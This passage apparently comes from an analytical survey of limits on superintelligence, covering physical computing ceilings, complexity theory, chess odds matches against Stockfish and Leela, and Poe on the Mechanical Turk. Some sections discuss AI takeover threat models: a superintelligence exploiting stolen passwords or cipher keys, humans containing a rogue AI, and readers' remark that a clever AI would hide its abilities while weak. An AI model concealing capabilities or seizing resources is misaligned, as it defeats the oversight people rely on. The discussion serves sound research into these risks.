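2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁹ bits

An agent that has seen the fifty-bit password can produce any million-bit message it likes. Fifty observed bits therefore allow a million bits of optimisation, so the conjecture is false.

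If the password has only one bit, a guess works half the time, so the agent has about half a million bits of optimisation without looking. Seeing the password adds the other half million. A longer message would make the gain larger, so there is no fixed limit on how much optimisation one observed bit can add. Wentworth suggested that the gain might have a limit relative to what the agent could do blind, since each bit in the password example roughly doubles the agent's optimisation. Doubling can't be the whole rule, because in the staircase light example the agent goes from zero bits of optimisation to one.

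This is consistent with the earlier theorems. Knowing the password raises the agent's chance of getting through from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, a gain of exactly 50 bits by the measure from *Do-Divergence*. The million bits come from the message, which the agent composed itself. In the Touchette–Lloyd theorem they belong to the blind term, because an agent that knew the password in advance could overwrite a million bits without observing anything.

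### The cost of using a lock

dr s suspected that the counterexample cheats, because copying a message over whatever was there before destroys information, and the laws of physics don't. The follow-up post therefore models the whole world as a tape of N bits that changes only through reversible steps. Locks turn out to be possible in this world too. A program can compare two bits and, if they match, swap two others. There is still no limit on what one observed bit can unlock, but using the lock has costs.

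Steering can require fuel, in the form of extra bits prepared in a known state. With a common type of reversible step, which swaps two bits if a third is 1, the simplest lock needs three steps and two extra bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1. Afterwards those two bits are no longer in a known state, so they can't be reused, much like the demon's memory once it is full. The same lock would work without fuel if the basic step were more complicated, so the need for fuel depends on the laws of the imagined world.

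The agent also has to know how the lock works. On a tape of a million bits, specifying the position of one bit takes about 20 bits. The three-step lock refers to nine positions, so the agent needs about 180 bits of knowledge to control a single bit. The rules always take more bits to write out in full than the agent gains in optimisation, but rules that follow a pattern can have much shorter descriptions. With the more complicated step, a lock controlling 1,000 bits takes about 80,000 bits to describe position by position. If the bits are next to each other and the agent can describe the rule as a loop, it takes only about 90. dr s compares this to the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere and so give a lot of control to anyone who learns them.

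If even a few rules are unknown to the agent, its plans gradually fail. In a world of *N* bits where a fraction *u* of the steps is unknown, each unknown step may disturb a bit the agent was relying on, and the number of undisturbed bits falls as e^(−ut/N) after *t* steps. With a million bits and 1% of the steps unknown, half the agent's bits are unreliable after about 69 million steps.

Some readers thought that the counterexample credits the password with work done elsewhere. One gave the example of a stolen login for a top player's account in an online game. The login may be only 40 bits long, but a thief who knew nothing about the game could do little with it, so the thief's existing knowledge should count too. dr s agreed, but said that a thief doesn't need to know the game's source code. Another reader argued that a switch with huge effects needed a huge amount of optimisation to build,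 and that whoever flips it adds only one bit.

This second objection is right about where the optimisation came from, but an agent can use a switch without having built it. A superintelligence that learned a bank's password could move the bank's money, and people would already have built the bank. On an uninhabited planet, it would have to build its own switches first.

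## How much computing do the laws of physics allow?

An agent that hasn't seen a password can find it by trying every possibility, if the lock allows enough attempts. A random 50-bit password has about 10¹⁵ possible values, and a computer that tests a billion per second would try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the time, so no computer could find a long enough password this way. The length needed depends on how fast a computer could possibly run.

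In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing the laws of physics allow an imagined "ultimate laptop", made of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. He assumed that its builders could control every particle in it, so that only the laws of physics would limit its performance. If the ultimate laptop can't finish a computation in a year, no real computer of the same mass and size can either.

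### From energy to speed

A computer works by changing from one state to another, as when a bit goes from 0 to 1. In quantum mechanics these changes take time, and a system with more energy can make them faster. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = πħ / 2E

to reach a state that is completely distinguishable from the one it started in. If each operation requires one such change, a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

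The total energy of a kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the laptop's top speed is

2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise this total, because each of N processors would have 1/N of the energy and run N times more slowly.

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. Even if the true figure is a million times higher, the ultimate laptop would be over 10²³ times faster than all of them combined. Ordinary laptops are much slower because nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their particles, and because they use many electrons to store each bit.

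### From entropy to memory

A system with N possible states can record log₂ N bits. Entropy measures the same thing in different units, so the laptop's memory is S/(k ln 2) bits, where S is the highest entropy it could have. Lloyd estimated S by supposing that all the matter turns into radiation, which fills the litre at 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. Radiation with energy E and temperature T has entropy 4E/(3T), which gives about 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, or 2 × 10³¹ bits.

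While running, the laptop would therefore be a litre of radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang".

Cooling the laptop would be even harder than containing it. It has to correct its errors, and by Landauer's principle erasing incorrect bits releases heat. At full speed, it could get rid of its errors only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. It would then give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need the same power coming in. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run more slowly.

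The speed limit is also less secure than it looks, because Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how quickly a computer can pass through completely distinguishable states, not how many steps it can run. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that could, on paper, run a program of any length in roughly the minimum time for flipping one bit. Its internal clock is a wave spread over a large part of the program, with idle steps added at both ends so that the wave starts before the real steps and mostly finishes after them. The computer passes through only about three completely distinguishable states, however many steps the program has.

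Jordan concludes that a speed limit requires further assumptions, for example about how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts this. Adding those two assumptions gives a limit for the laptop similar to Lloyd's. With 2 × 10³¹ bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, and light crosses that gap in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If every operation on a bit had to wait for a signal from its neighbour, the laptop could perform about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ operations per second, roughly three times Lloyd's figure. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a proven limit.

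### Less extreme computers

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of matter in its ordinary form, not converted to radiation. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and could flip it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is still 10¹⁹ times Reilly and Lloyd's figure for the whole world.

Today's chips are far from even this. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a modern transistor gives off about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that computers would take about 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop's speed if they kept improving at the rate of the previous half-century, though he thought such sustained improvement highly unlikely. He also warned that nobody may ever reach his limits. However, Markov notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits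 to Computation* (2014) that engineers have got round some earlier limits.

Lloyd also imagined squeezing the kilogram into a black hole 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It would be as fast as the ultimate laptop but would have only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits of memory, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Its advantage is that a signal could cross it in about the time of a single operation. In the one-litre laptop, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed it, so the laptop reaches full speed only on work that divides into many nearly independent parts. Nobody knows whether a black hole could run a program.

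### The whole universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same reasoning to everything we could have observed since the Big Bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, the region from which light has had time to reach us has a volume of about (ct)³ and contains an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

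ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations

The matter in this region could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. These figures are rough, because Lloyd left out factors such as 2 and π, and a second formula in the same paper gives a total over a hundred times larger. Lloyd's figure for the number of computations is much larger than Arbital's googol (10¹⁰⁰).

The estimate covers only the past, but waiting longer wouldn't help someone guessing passwords much. By Lloyd's formula, a universe ten times as old would have performed a hundred times as many operations, which is enough to guess a password less than seven bits longer.

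### What the ceilings exclude

If testing a candidate took only one operation, a computer that performed 2ⁿ operations could search through n unknown bits.

| Computer | Operations | Unknown bits it could search |
|---|---|---|
| All of today's computers for a year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 95 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter for a year | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 158 |
| The ultimate laptop for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
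| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

A random password of 61 keyboard characters has about 400 bits. Trying 400-bit passwords one by one is out of reach for any computer that physics allows. Given how rough Lloyd's estimate is, 400 bits would be borderline if a computer could test a password in one operation. No computer can, and if each test takes a thousand operations, every figure in the last column falls by 10.

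A quantum computer can find the password without trying the candidates one by one. In 1996 Lov Grover found a method that searches 2ⁿ candidates in about 2^(n/2) steps, and no quantum computer can do much better without some clue about where to look. For 400 bits that means 2²⁰⁰ steps, which the ultimate laptop could finish in about 94 years if each step were a single operation at full speed. In practice it would take far longer, because Grover's steps must run one after another. Dividing the search among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster. A password of 800 bits, or only 100 bytes, would be safe from this method too.

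### Is a high ceiling high enough?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky complains that people assume any bound must be "a reasonable-looking quantity on the scale I'm used to". His counterexample is a supernova, which is finite but deadly. He was discussing how much a mind can learn from its senses, but computing illustrates the point even better. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists Lloyd's work among the limits that no future hardware will overcome, so software that improves itself must eventually stop improving. That point could be as far above us as 10⁵⁰ operations per second is above a laptop.

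Even with all the computing the universe allows, exhaustive search can handle only fairly small problems. The universe's 10¹²⁰ operations are enough for a problem of size 10⁶⁰ if the work grows like n², but only for a size of about 399 if it grows like 2ⁿ. As far as anyone knows, the work does grow exponentially for many practical problems, at least when the method has to work in every case. Some critics conclude that even an enormous advantage in computing power would help a superintelligence very little.

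Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out this argument in eight steps, which come down to the following.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, such as NP or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
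4. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences, even in the long run.
5. Therefore AI will have only small consequences, however intelligent it becomes.

The technologist Ramez Naam used a similar argument against the idea that AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Branwen replies that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and so produce a mind as intelligent as itself. He also notes that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, whereas a successful AI could acquire more.

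In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argued that complexity theory is a more reliable basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do.

### Typical cases and good enough answers

Branwen accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its premises. When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no known method quickly finds the exact answer in every case, and few people need such a method.

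The *travelling salesman problem* asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. At one operation per route, the total number of operations available to the universe would be enough to compare every route through 81 cities. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. Similarly, a planning program solved a logical formula with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds, although trying every combination of values would be hopeless with 400 variables.

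An approximate answer is often as useful as an exact one. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference of less than 5 kilometres on a journey of 10,000 kilometres. AlphaFold also succeeded by approximation at protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem.

People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always track its location. Sometimes looking at the same problem differently is enough. Aaronson describes a formula that represents the problem of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Anyone can see that this is impossible, but large classes of algorithms need so many steps to prove it, an exponential number, that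 a faster computer would hardly help. A program that could count pigeons would finish immediately.

### Small advantages

In contests, slightly better performance often brings much greater rewards. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated 3358. By the standard formula, the program would score about 94% against him. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

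Go is a better example of a small advantage than a lead of 94% to 6%. Branwen cites an estimate that professional players lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with each move. One such mistake rarely matters, but a program that avoids most of them will nearly always win. Go is also evidence against the first two premises, because on large boards it belongs to a class of problems that may be even harder than NP. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that computationally hard problems would keep people in work, but he also noted that computers already play chess and Go at superhuman levels.

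Outside contests, the critics' premise is more plausible. A delivery company that shortens its routes by 1% saves about 1% of its fuel. Branwen answers that delivery companies have profit margins of only a few per cent, so even this saving could give one a major advantage over its rivals.

He also quotes Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not the ability to solve every problem in NP.

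### Problems with no known shortcut

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Branwen and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. This is too strong. In a LessWrong discussion of Branwen's essay, one reader pointed out that a problem's complexity is still decent evidence of how hard it is in practice, especially if we consider typical cases and approximate answers. lazygraduatestudent, an anonymous commenter who studies complexity theory, agreed with many of Branwen's objections but said that plenty of problems, such as predicting chaotic systems, are hard in practice and have theoretical reasons to be hard. The commenter still thought AI could kill everyone despite these limits.

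Ciphers are the critics' best example, because their designers remove the patterns that make other problems easier than they look. Many modern ciphers use a secret key of 256 random bits. Trying every key would take the ultimate laptop about 7 × 10¹⁸ years, or 500 million times the age of the universe. Grover's method needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but a quantum computer that performed a billion of them per second would still take around 10²² years. Finding a nearly correct key doesn't help either, because even one wrong bit normally produces gibberish.

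However, nobody has proved that these ciphers have no shortcut. Such a proof would also show that some problems in NP have no fast solution, which mathematicians have been unable to prove. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel raised a similar question about finding mathematical proofs. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit proofs would take a computer far longer than the universe has existed, but Gödel saw no obvious reason why a much faster method couldn't exist.

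Some ciphers have turned out to be weaker than their designers expected. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the prime factors of large numbers being hard to find. Aaronson notes that, as far as anyone knows, finding them is hard for both people and ordinary computers. But in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way for quantum computers to do it, so a large enough quantum computer could break those ciphers.

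No discovery or amount of computing power can break a one-time pad, a cipher whose secret key is random, as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so there is no way to pick out the right one. One-time pads are inconvenient because the sender has to deliver as much secret key as there is text to encrypt.

A spy can still read the message before the sender encrypts it. Branwen lists methods the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency planted bugs in computers on their way to customers, tapped the cables between data centres, and used legal orders to obtain keys. A superintelligence that couldn't break a cipher could also try to steal the key.

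## How much can skill make up for fewer resources?

Skill can make up for a lack of resources in many contests. For example, a spy who steals a cipher key needs much less computing power than someone who tries every key. But in tic-tac-toe, skill can't make up for an opponent's single extra move. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a careful adult can learn to play it without mistakes and will then never lose, even to AIXI. If the adult may put an X in the centre and another in a corner before AIXI starts, the adult can win every time.

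A superintelligence would have no advantage in a fair lottery either, but in this case that is because nobody can improve their odds except by buying more tickets.

Chess lies between these extremes. It is too complicated for people to play perfectly, but a computer can play it far better than they do. We can also use it to measure how much skill a resource is worth, because the stronger player can start without some pieces. Chess players call this giving *odds*. For example, a player who gives queen odds starts without a queen.

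### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In 2023, titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described a series of games against the program Stockfish 14. titotal's rating was about 1100 on the scale of the international chess federation, FIDE, and Stockfish's was about 3549. The formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game.

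titotal played on the website Lichess, with Stockfish at its highest level and thinking for one second per move.

| Stockfish starts without | titotal's extra material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | About half the games won |
| A rook | 15% | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| A knight | 8% | No wins in a few games |

The percentages use the traditional values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. At queen odds, titotal began with 39 points against 30 and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the lead would be 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. At rook odds, the extra rook was less useful because it stays in the corner for much of the game, so titotal had to play the opening as if material were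 equal.

titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome. People who discovered a rogue AI early might have such an advantage, since the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. But titotal admitted that the games don't show how large the advantage would have to be.

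An advantage is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player near international master strength (about 2400), 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces so often that an extra knight makes little difference.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used ratings to predict results at a higher level of play. It rated the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 and valued a pawn at about 200 points, so losing a queen should reduce AlphaZero's rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7%.

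### What a specialist can do

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has versions designed to play people at odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), David Navara easily won the program's first match against a top grandmaster, played at knight odds in March 2024. By December the developers had trained a network for odds games, and Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won none of his ten fast games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match against a third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, who had more time to think and still lost heavily.

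Benjamin, a former US champion, did better at a slow time control. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives his result and several others, mostly in posts by Kaufman, who helps to run Leela's odds-playing versions. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. After losing at knight odds, Nakamura said, "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all" (Chessdom, *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*).

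The table gives the opponent's starting time and the extra time per move. Leela normally takes only a second or two per move, even in slow games.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Date | Opponent's time | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara | March 2024 | 3 min + 2 s | 6 | 25% |
| A knight | Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 3 min + 2 s | 10 | 80% |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 83% |
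| A knight | Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 8 | 44% |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 94% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 88% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 68% |
| A rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | Early 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 41% |
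| A queen | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on Lichess | November 2024 to January 2025 | 1 min | 446 | 81% |

Xiong's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 games with a queen against a knight. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and won only after more practice.

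Leela's results at rook odds depend heavily on how long its opponents have to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these results at different speeds. Against players in the world's top 50 who had about three minutes each, Leela performed like a player rated 2909. In Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes, it performed at 2321. The difference of about 600 points is slightly more than the usual gap in quality between fast and slow human chess. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2400 would have an even match against Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would have one at knight odds.

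Winning with an extra rook still required great accuracy. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores over 90%. In the 2026 challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela. If each move carried a 1% risk of throwing away the win, a player would keep the win through 70 moves only 49% of the time, and a 3% risk would reduce this to 12%. This calculation is too simple, because one mistake rarely ruins a position with an extra queen, but it shows why a long game favours the side that makes fewer mistakes.

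Online results may exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move on to a harder challenge once they start winning, and play too quickly because Leela does. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the organisers offered prizes and ruled out cheating. They may even understate Leela's strength, because most of the opponents were young players who were probably better than their ratings.

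### Playing for mistakes

Without a queen, Leela is losing against perfect play. An engine that assumes perfect replies therefore has little basis for choosing between moves, except that some lose more slowly. Suppose a quiet move would score 2% on average against anyone, while a trap would score 50% if the opponent missed the only good reply and nothing otherwise. The engine chooses the quiet move because it assumes the opponent will find the reply. But if people miss that reply 40% of the time, the trap would score 0.4 × 50% = 20% on average against them, ten times as much as the quiet move.

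A program can use this idea without a detailed model of its opponent. The usual search examines a position many times and visits the moves that turn out well more often. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) does the same for Leela's own moves, but for the opponent's moves it fixes the proportions after a certain number of visits. If a tempting blunder received 30% of the early visits, it keeps receiving 30%, even after a deeper search would have rejected it. Leela can then search further ahead without treating the opponent as if it did the same.

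Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search method, searching more eventually made Leela play worse, because the search increasingly assumed the opponent would find replies that they would actually miss. Joshi says the new method added about 150 Elo points to Leela's strength against people online.

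Unfamiliar positions were another difficulty. Ordinary networks learn from games that start with all the pieces, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they sometimes played as if missing bishops were still on the board. The developers addressed both problems at once by training the new network on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human players. A reviewer on LessWrong noted that this makes it hard to tell which problem mattered more. Joshi's results suggest that assuming perfect replies weakens play by itself.

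Leela also avoids the exchanges that helped titotal. Kaufman explains that trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4, although the gap is one point in both cases. In a game shown by Lichess, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, a move that a strong engine would probably punish. The grandmaster Sadler says that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in these games than finding the best moves, even if that means giving up more pawns.

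### Does titotal's conclusion survive?

titotal's games showed how well Stockfish plays without a queen, but Stockfish was not the best player for the task. They therefore couldn't show how much skill can achieve from that position. Another LessWrong reviewer thought that Leela severely undermined the post's main result. This is fair as a criticism of the numbers, because an 1100-rated player would have very little chance of winning nine out of ten fast games against Leela at queen odds.

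The prediction about AlphaZero was also far off for fast chess. By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in games of a few minutes. That is at least 800 rating points above the predicted 1500. With enough time to think, a grandmaster would probably still win most games at these odds.

But titotal's general claim still holds. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on the ninth attempt when Leela started without its bishops and knights. Leela's results raise the estimate of how large an advantage people need, but they don't show that skill can overcome any disadvantage. A better program could raise the estimate further, for example by learning from an opponent's past games which mistakes that person tends to make.

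### What chess leaves out

Chess may understate the value of skill because the weaker player knows from the start that they are in a contest and can see every piece. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Readers of titotal's newsletter added that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. One noted that people regularly beat strategy games in which the computer cheats by giving itself vast extra resources.

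A chess player who starts without a queen can't build up resources outside the game, but people and companies can. A small advantage in growth can therefore outweigh a large disadvantage at the start. Suppose one company has $1 million and doubles it every year, while another has $100 million and adds 10% a year. The first overtakes the second within eight years. If the smaller company grew faster because of its skill, the larger one would have to use its advantage before then.

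Other rules of chess favour the side with fewer pieces. Each player makes one move at a time, so the side with more pieces can't use them all at once, the way an army can. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. In this model, an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to have an even chance, and an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective. A smaller army can still use skill to prevent the larger one from fighting all at once.

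Leela can also search thousands of continuations before choosing a move, using little time or computing power, and each move has exactly the same effect on the real board as it did in the search. A general or a biologist has to rely on an uncertain model of the world, and a single action may take months and a large budget.

Some of these differences favour skill and others favour resources, so nobody can convert a queen in chess into a number of soldiers or factories. A more plausible claim is that skill matters more in a complex domain than in a simple one, because the less skilled side has more strategies to overlook. A reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests extrapolating from tic-tac-toe to chess and then to Go, instead of relying on chess alone. But war is more complicated than Go partly because of hidden information and unpredictable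 events, which make planning harder for a superintelligence too.

### What human experts can learn

Research on human experts offers another way to judge how far skill can improve. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), argues that expertise consists largely of good mental representations, which let an expert recognise a situation and know what to do. His example is a firefighter whose crew was spraying a kitchen fire. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and the water had little effect. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

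When experts don't recognise a situation, they simulate what might happen. Sotala therefore asks how far AI could improve on people at recognising patterns and running simulations. Leela does something similar to both, using a network to pick out promising moves and a search to try them out. Sotala concludes that prediction has limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He also thinks nobody can rule out an AI gaining significant real-world abilities within a relatively short time.

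Sotala's evidence also suggests that progress will be uneven. People need feedback to become experts, and some professions provide very little. He cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right.

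A machine can play millions of practice games of chess and learn the result of each one. It could also read the records of every parole decision, but those records don't show what prisoners denied parole would have done if released.

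## Can a less capable mind set limits on a more capable one?

The grandmasters who played Leela could study its games first, but Edgar Allan Poe had to judge what a chess machine could do before anyone had built one. His essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", which Pollin (1997) reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)*, appeared shortly after the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Mechanical Turk in Richmond, Virginia. Poe was right that a man was hiding inside, but he also thought he could prove it "a priori", without examining the Turk.

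### Where Poe went wrong

Poe based his proof on a contrast between chess and the arithmetic done by Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He readily believed that Babbage's machine could compute astronomical tables, correct its own errors and print the results. He argued that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, but no move in chess does, since different spectators of a game would recommend different moves. Even if a machine had a fixed sequence of moves, the opponent's choices would interrupt it.

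Poe was right that one chess move does not determine the next. White has 20 legal first moves, Black has 20 replies to each, and the rules don't determine which move is played. But he wrongly inferred that a machine made of gears couldn't choose one either. A machine only needs a method that determines its move from the position, such as listing the legal moves alphabetically and taking the first. It would play terribly, but each move would be as determinate as a step in long division. A better method compares what the moves lead to, as Shannon's program does.

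A machine can respond to an opponent's free choices, as an example in Poe's own essay shows. He copied out a description of a clockwork magician built by a M. Maillardet. A spectator chose one of 20 medallions, each bearing a question, and put it in a drawer. The magician consulted his book and struck the wall with his wand, and two doors opened to show a suitable answer. The mechanism didn't need to predict the spectator's choice because it had a response to every medallion. A chess machine can treat its opponent's moves in the same way, although there are soon far too many possible positions to have a separate response to each.

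Comparing moves also requires *conditional branching*, doing one thing if a test succeeds and another if it fails. Babbage's Difference Engine couldn't do this, but by 1836 he was designing a machine that could. He later concluded that an automaton could play any game of skill.

Poe also made the opposite mistake. The Turk sometimes lost, and he argued that a real chess machine would always win, because the principle that let it play one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon's method does become perfect if the machine searches far enough, so Poe was partly right, but he ignored how much work the extension would take. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won only the rematch in 1997, as a reader points out on Arbital's *Deep Blue* page.

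Poe's argument about all machines depended on what he could imagine gears doing, but watching the Turk play gave him good evidence about that one machine. He noticed a slight movement beneath its left shoulder about two seconds before the arm moved. If the opponent took back a move during those two seconds, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back turned, so something other than Maelzel was evidently watching the opponent's board. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) picked out another of Poe's clues. Maelzel's assistant Schlumberger, who had no obvious duties, always disappeared during the games, and the exhibition stopped when he fell ill.

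### Predicting a better player

*Vinge's principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's article *Vinge's Principle* explains that if you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself.

The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him nobody else could write it either.

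One reader objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. If it thought for three minutes, a person checking one position per second would need over 1,100 years to find its move. The principle therefore applies to people who have limited time and must rely on their own judgement.

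The unpredictability also applies only to the moves, and we can often predict the result with confidence. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If the observer gave Deep Blue's actual choice a 50% chance at every turn, RandomBlue would have about one chance in a trillion of matching it for 40 moves. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is therefore probably a strong one that the observer overlooked, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

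We can set a ceiling on what a more capable mind can do without predicting its moves. Someone who learned chess yesterday can be certain that Deep Blue will never checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because no such checkmate exists. Yudkowsky (2015) gives a similar example in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can be confident because the relevant rules are known, and ceilings are much less reliable when some of them aren't.

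### The air conditioner

Suppose a person in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They might think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. A visitor from our time gives them an exact drawing of an air conditioner, but doesn't explain it or show them one working. Yudkowsky argues that they wouldn't recognise the drawing as a way to cool a house.

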